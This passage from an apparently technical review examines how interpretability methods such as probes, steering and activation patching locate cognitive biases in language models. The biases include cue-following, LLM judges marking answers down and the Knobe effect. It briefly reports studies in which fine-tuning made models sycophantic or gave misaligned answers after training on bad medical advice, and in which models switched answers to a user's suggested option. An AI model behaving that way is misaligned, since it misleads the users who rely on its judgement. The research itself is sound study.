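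Steering subtracted the direction from the final position in every layer. This corrected 7% to 20% of flipped answers, while random directions corrected less than 5%, so the direction clearly has some causal effect. The effect is modest partly because the researchers chose, for each model, the strength that corrected the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the right ones. On Llama, five times that strength corrected about 29% but lost more than 10% of the right answers. The percentages therefore measure how much steering can correct within that limit, and are a poor guide to how much of the bias depends on the direction.

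These results apply to models that answer immediately. In a pilot where models wrote out their reasoning first, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one for immediate answers.

### The bias or the coming answer

Flipped and resisted pairs differ in the answer the model is about to output. Two-thirds of the way through the network, activations at the final position may already partly encode that answer, so a direction that separates the two groups could reflect only the answer.

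The simplest version of this worry is that the direction represents a particular letter. If the cues pointed to C more often than the right answers did, for example, a direction that represented C would predict flips. To check, Gupta and colleagues balanced the letters in both groups and repeated the analysis. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, no change was statistically significant, and the new directions stayed close to the old ones. These results make it unlikely that the direction represents a letter.

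The direction may instead track how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many directions researchers label "correctness", "safety" or "social bias" actually follow the probabilities the model gives to its own answers. They define an answer's mass as the total probability of every continuation that leads to it. Before the model answers, they measure how concentrated the masses are by summing their squares. Masses of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82, while two masses of 0.5 give 0.5.

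In four base models, a linear probe on the last token of the question predicted this concentration fairly well. Given two new questions, it picked the one with the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time. AUROC is also the share of pairs that a probe orders correctly, so these figures are close to Gupta and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.82. If cues tend to change answers that the model had low confidence in, a confidence direction could explain much of their result.

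To separate the effect of correctness labels from that of the model's probabilities, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes to recognise correct answers. They trained one set only on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability, and the other only on pairs in which it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. On new questions, the first set chose correct answers more often than a simple baseline based on the answers' log-probabilities, and the second set did so less often. They also trained probes on pairs of *wrong* answers, ranked by probability, and these probes still picked out correct answers.

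Steering showed the same pattern. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, already had more probability mass.

Yu and colleagues did not test Gupta and colleagues' cues, and their account only partly fits the July steering results. A push that merely unsettled whichever answer was ahead should have overturned right answers about as often as cued ones. On Gemma, steering corrected 14.6% of flipped answers and overturned 2.3% of resisted ones, and on Qwen it corrected 20.1% and overturned 5.2%. This suggests that the direction favours the right answer over the cued one. But the difference was much smaller on Mistral, at 13.2% and 9.6%, and the models may have preferred their flipped answers by smaller margins. Comparing flipped and resisted questions on which the model was equally confident without the cue would help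 to separate the two explanations.

What a direction carries matters for locating a bias. If it carries the cue's influence, it is a stage in the process that produces the bias. If it carries the model's confidence or its leaning towards an answer, it either arises after the cue has taken effect or exists with or without one.

### Similar cues, different directions

If one mechanism made models give in to every kind of cue, the directions for different cues should be similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which for directions of length 1 is their dot product *d*₁ · *d*₂. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

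The fake earlier answer and the user's suggestion are similar cues, since both give the model a candidate answer. The cosine between their directions was 0.40 in Gemma, 0.34 in Qwen, 0.33 in OLMo, 0.12 in Mistral and −0.25 in Llama. In Qwen, the directions for the suggestion, the irrelevant fact, the mislabelled examples and the "squares" examples were much closer, with pairwise cosines between 0.72 and 0.85. The same four directions were mostly unrelated in Llama. Gupta and colleagues conclude that whether two cues share a direction depends more on the model than on the kind of cue.

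The cosine similarity between directions was a poor guide to their effects. In Llama, directions for different cues had an average cosine of only about 0.07, yet steering against one cue with another cue's direction corrected 21.9% of flipped answers. That is three-quarters of the 29.2% corrected with the cue's own direction, while a random direction corrected 0.8%.

This can happen because, in the steering formula, only a direction's overlap with *w*, the part that later layers use, affects the answer. Two directions can each have a fair overlap with *w* but differ in thousands of other coordinates, which leaves their cosine near zero. The steering results therefore don't establish whether the cues act through shared or separate mechanisms. The low cosines are compatible with shared mechanisms, and the successful transfer may come from a shared effect on the final choice after separate processes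 have handled each cue.

### Before and after tuning

Gupta and colleagues also ran the five base models on the same prompts as the tuned models. The table gives the numbers of flipped and resisted pairs, and flipped pairs as a share of the two combined.

| Family | Base: flipped / resisted | Base rate | Tuned: flipped / resisted | Tuned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 6,733 | 47% |
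| Gemma-2-9B | 62 / 3,925 | 2% | 5,222 / 11,236 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 / 1,342 | 7% | 5,626 / 5,664 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 / 3,427 | 8% | 7,146 / 3,900 | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 / 4,668 | 54% | 3,677 / 11,906 | 24% |

The paper compares raw counts, in which Mistral's base model had 1.7% as many flips as the tuned one. This exaggerates the difference, because the base model produced only an eighth as many usable pairs. Per usable pair, it flipped about 13% as often. In Llama, the difference is very large by either measure.

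The base models may not have been resisting anything. On one set of questions, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all had 0 flipped and 81 resisted pairs. Four unrelated models are unlikely to get the same number right by working out the answers, but they would if each gave the same letter every time. Such a model is right whenever that letter is correct, and no cue can change its answer, so under the definitions it counts as having known the answer and resisted. This would fit the October finding that base models rarely answer properly in chat format.

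Qwen is the exception, since its base model followed cues more often than its tuned model. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter some of the pretraining data and to write some of it. This may explain the difference, but their comparison can't test that. If it does, Qwen's base model had already learned from tuned models during pretraining, so the two stages aren't cleanly separate.

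#### Looking for the direction in the base model

A base model could in principle register a cue without acting on it. However, the base model flipped on only 11 pairs, too few to give a useful average. The researchers therefore labeled prompts by whether the tuned model had flipped or resisted, ran them through the base model, and trained a probe on the base model's activations to tell the two groups apart.

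Such a probe could succeed just because the flipped questions were harder. To control for this, a second probe was trained on the same questions without the cue. The difference between the two probes' AUROCs shows how much of the first probe's performance depends on the cue. In the four families other than Qwen, this difference was small, between 0.01 and 0.09. Most of it came from the user's suggestion, for which the average AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without. For the fake earlier answer, the cue added nothing.

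The signal looks stronger after tuning, but the three- to fivefold amplification that the paper infers from these results isn't reliable, because the paper measures the signal differently in base and tuned models. For base models, it subtracts the AUROC without the cue from the AUROC with it, which removes the effect of question difficulty. For tuned models, it subtracts the AUROC of a random direction, which leaves that effect in.

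The borrowed labels also limit the conclusion, because they record which questions made the *tuned* model give in. If a base model registered every cue equally strongly, its activations would look the same in both groups and the probe would fail. A low AUROC therefore rules out a base model that already distinguishes the questions on which the tuned model gives in, but not one that represents the cues well without making that distinction.

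OLMo-2's developers released checkpoints from each stage of tuning, which makes it possible to see when the bias appeared. The flip rate, measured over all questions the model could answer without the cue, rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which the model imitates example responses. The direction was also close to its final form by then, with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.759 in the final model, and a cosine of 0.83 with the final direction. Later training on preferences and rewards changed little. These results come from a single model family, but they suggest that ordinary imitation of assistant responses produced most of the effect, which agrees with the October experiment on 200 ordinary examples.

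#### Level and profile

Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, which shows how tuning changes the *level* of a bias. In their cross-tuning experiments, Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with each other, which shows what determines a model's *profile*, meaning which biases are strong and which are weak. Itzhak and colleagues' finding that a model's biases depend more on its base model than on its tuning data therefore need not contradict Gupta and colleagues' results.

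Both can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Base models P and Q score 0 on two biases. After tuning on either of two datasets, P scores 0.6 on the first bias and 0.2 on the second, while Q scores 0.2 and 0.6. Comparing the models before and after tuning shows that tuning produced all of the bias, while comparing the four tuned models shows that they group by base model and that the choice of dataset made no difference.

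So tuning may set the level of these biases while pretraining sets their profile. This is plausible but far from established, because the two groups used different models and mostly different biases, and only Itzhak and colleagues included anchoring. The October results also weaken the claim that tuning sets the level. If base models follow cues about as often when the questions are given as plain text, tuning may mainly determine whether the bias appears in chat format.

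### Directions for judgement biases

The cues above all point to an option, whereas an anchor pulls on an estimate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, come closer to anchoring. They are a different group from the one behind SynAnchors, and they studied Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about ten times the size of Gupta and colleagues' models. They sorted biases into four families:

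- judgement biases, with anchoring as one of 30 types
- information-processing biases, such as preferring whichever of two items comes first
- social biases, such as answering from a stereotype when the question gives no basis for an answer
- response biases, such as picking the first option in an opinion survey

They computed one direction per family, so anchoring is mixed with 29 other biases and has no direction of its own.

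#### What the probes detected

In a first attempt, the biased prompts contained a trigger, and the control prompts also had an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts. Probes distinguished the two more than 99% of the time, even in layer 0, before the network had done much processing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues recognised that the probes had learned to detect the instruction, and rejected the result.

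In the new design, both prompts have a "Reasoning Guidance" passage of the same token length, followed by the same task. For judgement biases, one version adds that such heuristics "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and the other adds that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". Probes now averaged 97.8%, and the researchers take this as evidence that the models encode the biases as directions.

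The new design removes the simplest shortcut, but the two prompts still contain different guidance. A probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting whether the guidance recommended the heuristic or warned against it, and any competent language model has to represent that difference to read the text. The labels depend only on the prompts, so the probe's accuracy would be just as high if the model gave the same answer both times.

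The researchers rejected the first design, arguing that a real representation of bias should become clearer with depth and that near-perfect accuracy in early layers is a sign of superficial cues. The same objection applies to the second design, where accuracy was near-perfect in most layers for three of the four families, and for social biases in Llama it peaked at layer 2 of 80. Gupta and colleagues' lower AUROCs are better evidence of bias, because the two groups they compared differ in how the model responded to the same kind of prompt.

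#### What the steering changed

Huang, Zhang and colleagues then subtracted each direction during generation and counted the responses that met their criteria for bias. At the best settings, the share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%. Judgement and information-processing biases needed the strongest steering, at strengths of 2.6 to 3.0. Steering against them worked best at layers 10 to 15 of 80 in Llama and at layer 0 in Qwen. Social and response biases needed weaker steering, especially in Qwen, where strengths of 0.3 to 0.4 at layer 10 were enough. The researchers interpret these results as showing two clusters of biases, deep-seated judgement errors and shallower habits from alignment training.

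The probes, by contrast, mostly performed best around layer 40. The two results are compatible, since information may be easiest to read at layers well past the one where steering has the most effect. But steering at an early layer also affects more of the network, so it can disturb more.

Steering against biases can also weaken a model's general abilities. Steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its average score on 25 general benchmarks by 19.0 percentage points and its score on a test of medical questions by 50.5. Steering against information-processing biases lowered the average by 10.8 points. Llama lost less than 1 point on average, but the researchers measured this at a steering strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. Their figures do not show that Llama can achieve a larger reduction in bias without losing general ability.

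In a preliminary test, the researchers asked the steered models ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. In the same round of tests, strengths of 3 to 8 removed all measured bias. A model that fails such easy questions may also be unable to produce an answer that counts as biased, so a lower bias score may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

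The comparison with random directions strongly supports this reading. At a strength of 1.5, the judgement direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. In Qwen the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. Across both models and all four families, no learned direction did significantly better than random ones, or than directions perpendicular to it. The paper attributes the results partly to general disturbance but maintains that the learned directions have a small, consistent advantage. The advantage is not consistent, because random directions had the larger effect in three of the eight cases. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' directions, these did not pass the comparison with random ones, so *CogBias* gives no good evidence that judgement biases, including anchoring, lie along the directions it found.

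#### Comparing directions between models

The directions from Llama and Qwen had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Huang, Zhang and colleagues infer that each model represents biases in its own way, although steering reduces them at similar rates.

The inference doesn't follow, because coordinates in different networks have no common meaning. If we copy the two-coordinate model, rotate the copy's activation space by 90 degrees and adjust its weights to match, the copy behaves identically, but *d* becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with the original is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Two networks that represent a bias in the same way can therefore have perpendicular directions. Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so the average cosine between their directions will be close to zero whatever the networks have in common. This also explains why probes failed to transfer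 from one model to the other, with 49.7% accuracy.

A meaningful comparison requires aligning the two models' activation spaces first. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) aligned three models by running them on the same 500 ordinary questions and finding the rotations that best matched their activations. After alignment, the cosines between bias directions were between 0.47 and 0.62, while unrelated directions would give about 0, with a typical spread of 0.03. The models and biases were different from those in *CogBias*, but the result shows that comparing directions without alignment can miss a good deal of shared structure.

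### Judges that mark answers down

Xu and colleagues studied models that grade answers from 1 to 10. They added a cue to each answer without changing its content, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful, a mark asking for a citation, or a remark that the author is a known extremist. The 87% note lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B from 5.84 to 4.28. Favourable cues had less effect, and some lowered scores instead of raising them. A note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful lowered the average to 5.38. This shift is a bias but not an anchoring-type one, because the score moves away from the cue.

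To find a direction for each cue, they used only cases where the score had moved at least 2 points the expected way. They computed each direction in six ways, some based on average differences and some on classifiers. Directions from methods of the same kind had cosine similarities above 0.9 with each other, but those from different kinds had similarities of only 0.55 to 0.65. For the cues they analysed, a single direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in how the activations moved, and five directions accounted for 83% to 89%. A single bias direction is therefore a simplification of a space with about three to five dimensions.

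#### Steering in both directions

Xu and colleagues steered one layer at a time. Adding the direction to a run without a cue lowered the score, as the cue does. Subtracting it from a run with a cue removed 52% to 62% of the difference between the cued and original scores, or 45% to 54% when they computed the direction from other examples. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15% of the difference.

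They also tried two kinds of substitute direction at the same strength and layer. The table shows how far the scores moved in Llama-3.1-8B, measured as the average number of points by which one set of scores must shift to match the other.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinion | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
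| Doubtful sourcing | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Lack of revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had little effect, so general disturbance can't explain the result as it could in *CogBias*. But a random direction hardly overlaps with whatever the final layers use to produce the score, so this comparison can't rule out that the bias direction is just a "lower score" direction. The middle column tests that possibility by substituting another cue's direction. The substitutes moved scores 39% to 45% as far as the cue's own direction, whereas they would have worked equally well if every direction simply lowered scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that the cues share part of a common space and that each also has a distinct component.

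Steering may not reproduce the effect of the written cues. The researchers chose the steering strength that moved scores the most without producing invalid answers or disrupting the ranking too much, and the scores moved about twice as far as they had with the written cues. Several of the largest effects also came from steering the last layer, where the model has already processed the cue and is about to produce the score, so these effects are weak evidence of where the bias arose.

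#### Detecting a cue and predicting its effect

Xu and colleagues distinguished detecting an unfavourable cue from predicting whether it would change the judge's score. A classifier using the judge's activations detected whether an answer carried such a cue with an AUROC of 0.97. A simple linear model based on the bias directions predicted whether the judge would lower the score by at least one point, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training.

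The first task is much like the one in *CogBias*, and a probe can succeed at it even when the cue doesn't affect the judge's decision. The drop from 0.97 to 0.82 shows that encoding a cue in the activations is different from being influenced by it. The second task is more useful for detecting a bias rather than only its trigger.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the answers and asked it to predict which would lose points, and it scored about 0.63. This doesn't quite show that activations contain something the text lacks, because the linear model was trained on thousands of this judge's decisions and GPT-4o-mini was given none. The cues also differ in strength, from an average loss of 1.56 points for other reviewers' opinions to 0.07 for an unfavourable tone, so a classifier could do well just by learning which cues lower this judge's scores most. A text classifier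 trained on the same decisions would be a fairer comparison.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared their models with base versions, so their results don't show which stage of training produced the directions. All three groups also knew in advance which cue to look for, unlike researchers who search for a direction without knowing the bias.

Xu and colleagues claim only what they call interventional sufficiency, meaning that adding the direction is enough to produce biased scores. A real cue in the judge's input may produce the same scores through a different mechanism. Identifying that mechanism, they say, would require path patching or causal tracing, which replace activations at chosen points to test how an effect passes through the network.

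## Exchanging activations between prompts and between models

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Unlike steering, it inserts values that a network actually produced, which makes the result easier to tie to a particular difference between two runs. The copied values can come from the same model run on a different prompt, or from a different model run on the same prompt.

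### Three runs and a ratio

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs. For the pelican question, they could go like this:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads the prompt in which the slot machine stops on 114, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. *Altered run.* The model reads the same prompt with X characters in place of the number.
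3. *Patched run.* The model reads the altered prompt again, but at one layer and one token position the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one.

"Clean" only means that this run shows the behaviour under study, so here it is the run with the anchor. To score the patch, the researcher picks two answers, such as "8" and "6", and computes the logit difference (LD), the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6":

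normalised effect = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD clean − LD altered)

Suppose the LD is 2.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the altered run and 0.8 in the patched run. The effect is (0.8 + 1.0)/(2.0 + 1.0), or 0.6, so patching this one activation restores 60% of the anchor's influence on the choice between the two answers. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows which activations carry that influence.

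The map depends on how the two prompts differ. If X characters replace the 114, the patch traces everything the model does with a number in that place. If a 3 replaces it, the patch traces only what depends on the number's size. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds those that track the language.

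They also warn that a patch can get a positive score on the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the example, the logit for "6" in the altered run is 1.0 higher than the logit for the other answer. A patch that damages the model so that both answers get the same logit raises the difference to 0 and scores 0.33, even though it carries no information about the anchor. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this.

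### Restoring an effect and breaking it

The three runs test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the anchor's effect. To test whether the activation is necessary, a researcher can try to break the effect by running the prompt with the anchor and inserting the activation from the altered run. If the LD falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the patch has broken (2.0 − 1.4)/3.0, or 20%, of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

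Suppose an MLP block shifts the estimate only if one head delivers the anchor's size and another marks it as a number, and the X characters trigger neither head. Breaking either head's output then removes the bias, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the heads are instead redundant, restoring either one brings the bias back, but breaking only one doesn't remove it. Patching single heads in only one direction can therefore miss important components. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that more than one set of components can pass the restoring test.

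The residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, so a patch at layer 20 replaces the combined output of all 20 layers at that position. The patch may therefore succeed even if layer 20 contributed nothing to the effect.

### Causal tracing of anchoring

Huang and colleagues traced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six two-step questions and four irrelevant-number questions, chosen at random from those that met their thresholds for anchoring.

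They did not replace the anchor with other text. Instead, they added random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the tokens they wanted to study. In the two-step questions, these included the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of each question. They then restored one activation at a time, inside an attention or MLP block, and measured how much closer the model's next-token probabilities came to those of the clean run. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

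restoration score = KL(clean, altered) − KL(clean, patched)

In the attention blocks, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" clearly mattered, but not much more than the subject of the second question. In the MLP blocks, they mattered less than the subject. The model's own first answer had almost no effect, which is some evidence against the idea that two-step anchors work by committing the model to "higher" or "lower". Irrelevant numbers also contributed, though less than the subject. The anchor's tokens had almost all their effect before the middle layers, so Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, happening mainly in the early layers, where the network combines tokens into larger units of meaning.

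The score, however, measures how well a patch recovers the whole answer, and the anchor's effect is only part of that. The noise disrupted both the anchor and the subject of the question. Suppose the clean run gives "6" a probability of 20%, "8" 70% and "The" 10%. Noise changes these to 10%, 10% and 80%, and a patch changes them to 45%, 45% and 10%. The KL divergence falls from 1.29 to 0.15, a recovery of 89%. The patch has made the model likely to answer with a number again, but it hasn't restored the preference for "8" over "6", which was the anchor's effect.

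Noise can also distort localization results. When Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a similar name. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, certain heads normally put 58% of their attention on that name. Swapping the names kept this pattern, with the roles reversed. Noise disrupted the mechanism as well as the information, leaving the heads' attention split almost equally between the names, at 26% and 21%.

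Even a clean result at the anchor's position would not show that anchoring changes the estimate in early layers. In the toy model, restoring the anchor's position after layer 2 does nothing because the head in that layer has already read it, yet the estimate doesn't change until layer 3. Huang and colleagues' results fit this sequence equally well. They averaged the tokens they had not singled out, so a late step at the final position would have been hard to see. Their results support the narrower claim that other positions get the information they need from the anchor's tokens before the middle layers. Circuit tracing, which also finds early pathways in Llama models, is a better test of when the estimate changes.

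### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can keep the prompt fixed and exchange activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version to find out what fine-tuning contributed. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which then got better at tracking which object was in which box.

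Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a coarser version of this method to the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one even if the person responsible cared equally little about both. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused their deaths intentionally. The same question about location applies to the Knobe effect, although it is not an anchoring-type bias, since the harm doesn't point to any particular rating.

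Raimondi and colleagues used 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones, and collected 283 ratings for each. The gap is the average rating for the harmful scenarios minus the average for the helpful ones. The last column gives the smallest gap they obtained by patching.

| Model | Base: harm / help | Base gap | Tuned: harm / help | Tuned gap | Smallest patched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
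| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

People had a gap of 3.15 in an earlier study with 20 of the same scenarios. The gap also rose in other model sizes, from −0.05 to 1.70 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.39 to 6.07 in Gemma-2-27B.

The tuned models clearly show the effect, but it is less clear that the base models could do the task well enough to show it. For the three base models in the table, the average rating over 40 scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 between repetitions. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give 0.5. So unless ratings within a repetition tended to rise and fall together, the base models' ratings were at least as scattered as random picks. The gaps in Llama and Gemma are too consistent to be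 chance, so the scenario had some effect on these models' ratings, but a bias would be hard to see in ratings this erratic.

Raimondi and colleagues first compared average activations for harmful and helpful scenarios to locate the effect. The differences were larger in the tuned models, especially in the middle-to-late layers. This evidence is correlational, and stories about deaths and rescues differ in much more than how intentional the outcome seems. They then replaced the tuned model's residual stream with the base model's, one layer at a time. The gap almost disappeared when they patched the best layer. They concluded that the bias is localised in a specific set of layers and that patching a single critical layer is enough to remove it.

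### What a swap at one layer replaces

Their algorithm runs the base model up to layer *l*, then feeds its residual stream into the tuned model's remaining layers. The output therefore doesn't depend on anything the tuned model computed in layers 1 to *l*. If the gap disappears when *l* is 20, the bias depends on a change that fine-tuning made somewhere in the first 20 layers.

At the last layer, the hybrid is the base model except for the final conversion into logits, so its gap should be close to the base model's. Because Mistral's base gap was 0.06, the method was almost certain to find a layer with a gap near zero, wherever the bias was.

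The toy model shows what this kind of swap can and cannot distinguish. In version A, fine-tuning trained the head in layer 2 to set the flag for the anchor, which layer 3 could already use. In version B, fine-tuning also trained layer 3 to use the flag. The table gives the answer after a high anchor. An answer of 8 kg is biased, and 6 kg is not.

| Layers from the first model | A: base first, then tuned | B: base first, then tuned | A: tuned first, then base | B: tuned first, then base |
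|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 kg | 8 kg | 6 kg | 6 kg |
| 1 | 8 kg | 8 kg | 6 kg | 6 kg |
| 1–2 | 6 kg | 6 kg | 8 kg | 6 kg |
| 1–3 | 6 kg | 6 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| 1–4 | 6 kg | 6 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |

Raimondi and colleagues ran the swap with the base model's layers first and the fine-tuned model's layers after them. In the toy model, that swap removes the bias at layers 2, 3 and 4, even though layer 4 does nothing, so a search for the layer with the smallest bias could return any of the three. The full curve over layers is more useful, because the drop between layers 1 and 2 shows where the first necessary change is. For the Knobe effect, Raimondi and colleagues show this curve only as a heat map and report a number only for its minimum.

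The curve still looks the same in both versions. They differ in the reverse swap, where the tuned model comes first. The bias then appears once layer 2 is in place in version A but only after layer 3 in version B.

A narrower patch would replace only what one layer *adds* to the tuned model's residual stream, much as Prakash and colleagues did with individual heads. In the toy model, this removes the bias at layers 2 and 3 and has no effect at layers 1 and 4. This method identifies the layers that carry the bias during a run, which are not always the ones that fine-tuning altered. In version A, layer 3 has the same weights in both models, and its contribution differs only because the base model never sets the flag.

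### How a gap can reach zero

The smallest patched gaps were below the base models' gaps, 0.00 against 0.24 in Llama and 0.03 against 0.51 in Gemma. These hybrids distinguished between harm and help less than either of the models they came from, so the patch did not simply restore the base model's behaviour.

One possible reason is that the hybrids gave nearly every scenario the same rating. A model that always answers 5 has a gap of zero, but it is no longer judging intentions. Gemma's gap of 0.03 would fit this explanation. The algorithm as written takes one rating per scenario, so with whole-number ratings the gap changes in steps of 1/40, or 0.025. A hybrid that gave 79 identical ratings and one that was a point higher could produce Gemma's figure, but so could a hybrid with varied ratings that happened to balance. The two average ratings and their spread would help distinguish these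 cases, as would a few scenarios in which someone plainly did or did not act on purpose.

Choosing the best of many layers also makes a gap near zero more likely to appear by chance. If the hybrids' ratings were random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap at any one layer would have a standard deviation of about 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and if their gaps were independent, the gap closest to zero would be within 0.05 points of it about six times in seven. The layers are not independent, so the probability is lower, but the problem remains. A fairer test would choose the layer using half of the scenarios and measure the gap on the other half.

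Raimondi and colleagues checked whether patching had damaged the models in general. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.1 percentage points in Llama, 0.2 in Mistral and 1.5 in Gemma, so a general breakdown is unlikely. But none of the benchmarks involves giving a rating from 0 to 10, so a patched model could do well on them and still give the same rating every time.

Large changes on individual benchmarks also cancel out in the averages. Mistral lost 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gained 5.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On three of the four benchmarks, the patched Mistral scored closer to the base model than to the tuned one. The patch seems to have reversed much of Mistral's fine-tuning, and the Knobe effect may have disappeared as part of that reversal.

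### Swapping early and late layers in every combination

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran several of the missing controls, though not on biases. Zhou divided each network at a chosen layer and tested all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and tuned models. At the first token where the two models disagreed, the LD was the logit of the tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's choice. This gives two estimates of what the tuned late layers contribute:

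effect after base layers = LD(base early, tuned late) − LD(base early, base late)

effect after tuned layers = LD(tuned early, tuned late) − LD(tuned early, base late)

The *interaction* is the second minus the first. It is near zero if the late layers work equally well on both models' activations, and positive if they work better on the tuned model's.

Zhou divided five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models about 60% of the way through their layers. The tuned model's late layers raised the LD by 0.76 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 2.44 when they followed the tuned model's own, an interaction of 1.68. The interaction stayed positive at every division from 40% depth to the final block, so the finding did not depend on one choice of layer. As a check on the procedure, Zhou also patched each model's activations back into itself and got exactly the original output.

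In a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for mathematics, by contrast, the late layers contributed 3.43 on mathematical prompts when they received activations from the base model's early layers, and 3.28 when they received activations from the tuned model's own early layers. A large learned effect can therefore work about as well on activations from a model that never had the training.

The way a model learns a behaviour also affects the result. Zhou trained pairs of LoRA adapters to give identical responses, such as an answer in reverse order, with one adapter responding to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes. The codes increased the interaction by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, although both adapters learned the task almost perfectly. The same behaviour can thus depend on the early layers to very different degrees.

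These results suggest another explanation for the vanishing Knobe gap. Late layers in instruction-tuned models often depend on the kind of activations they received in training, so feeding them the base model's activations may weaken many learned behaviours at once. For Llama, Raimondi and colleagues report the gap for three of the four combinations of early and late layers: 0.24 for the base model, 1.60 for the tuned model and 0.00 for base layers followed by tuned ones. The fourth, tuned layers followed by base ones, would be the most informative. A gap near 1.60 would mean that the changes in the early layers are enough to produce the bias, while a gap near 0.24 would mean that the bias needs changes in both the early and late layers.

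Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, using Llama-3.2-1B and 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The patches made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, mainly when applied to the middle layers, and Chaudhury concluded that alignment is localised there. But if the swap covered every token position, patching the last layer should have turned the base model almost entirely into the tuned one. In that case, the small effect Chaudhury found in the late layers would mean that the two models hardly differ on this measure. The peak in the middle layers may then come from mixing two networks, and it is weak evidence of where the effects of tuning are located.

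### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Researchers can also locate a bias by token position. When an attention head draws on earlier text, it uses two vectors from each position, a key and a value. The model stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier positions influence later ones only through this cache, so exchanging caches lets one model process the prompt and another generate the answer.

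Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged key-value caches between original and fine-tuned models in both directions, using three models and twelve learned behaviours. They added LoRA adapters to instruction-tuned models, so their comparison covers only this extra training. Training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 7.2%. The original model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far.

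Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred with the cache, and mostly disappeared when the tuned model had to use the original model's cache. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format mostly neither transferred nor disappeared. Sycophancy, which the models learned from examples about geography, followed the same pattern as the habits, but the effect generally depended on exchanging more of the cache, including the part for the answer itself.

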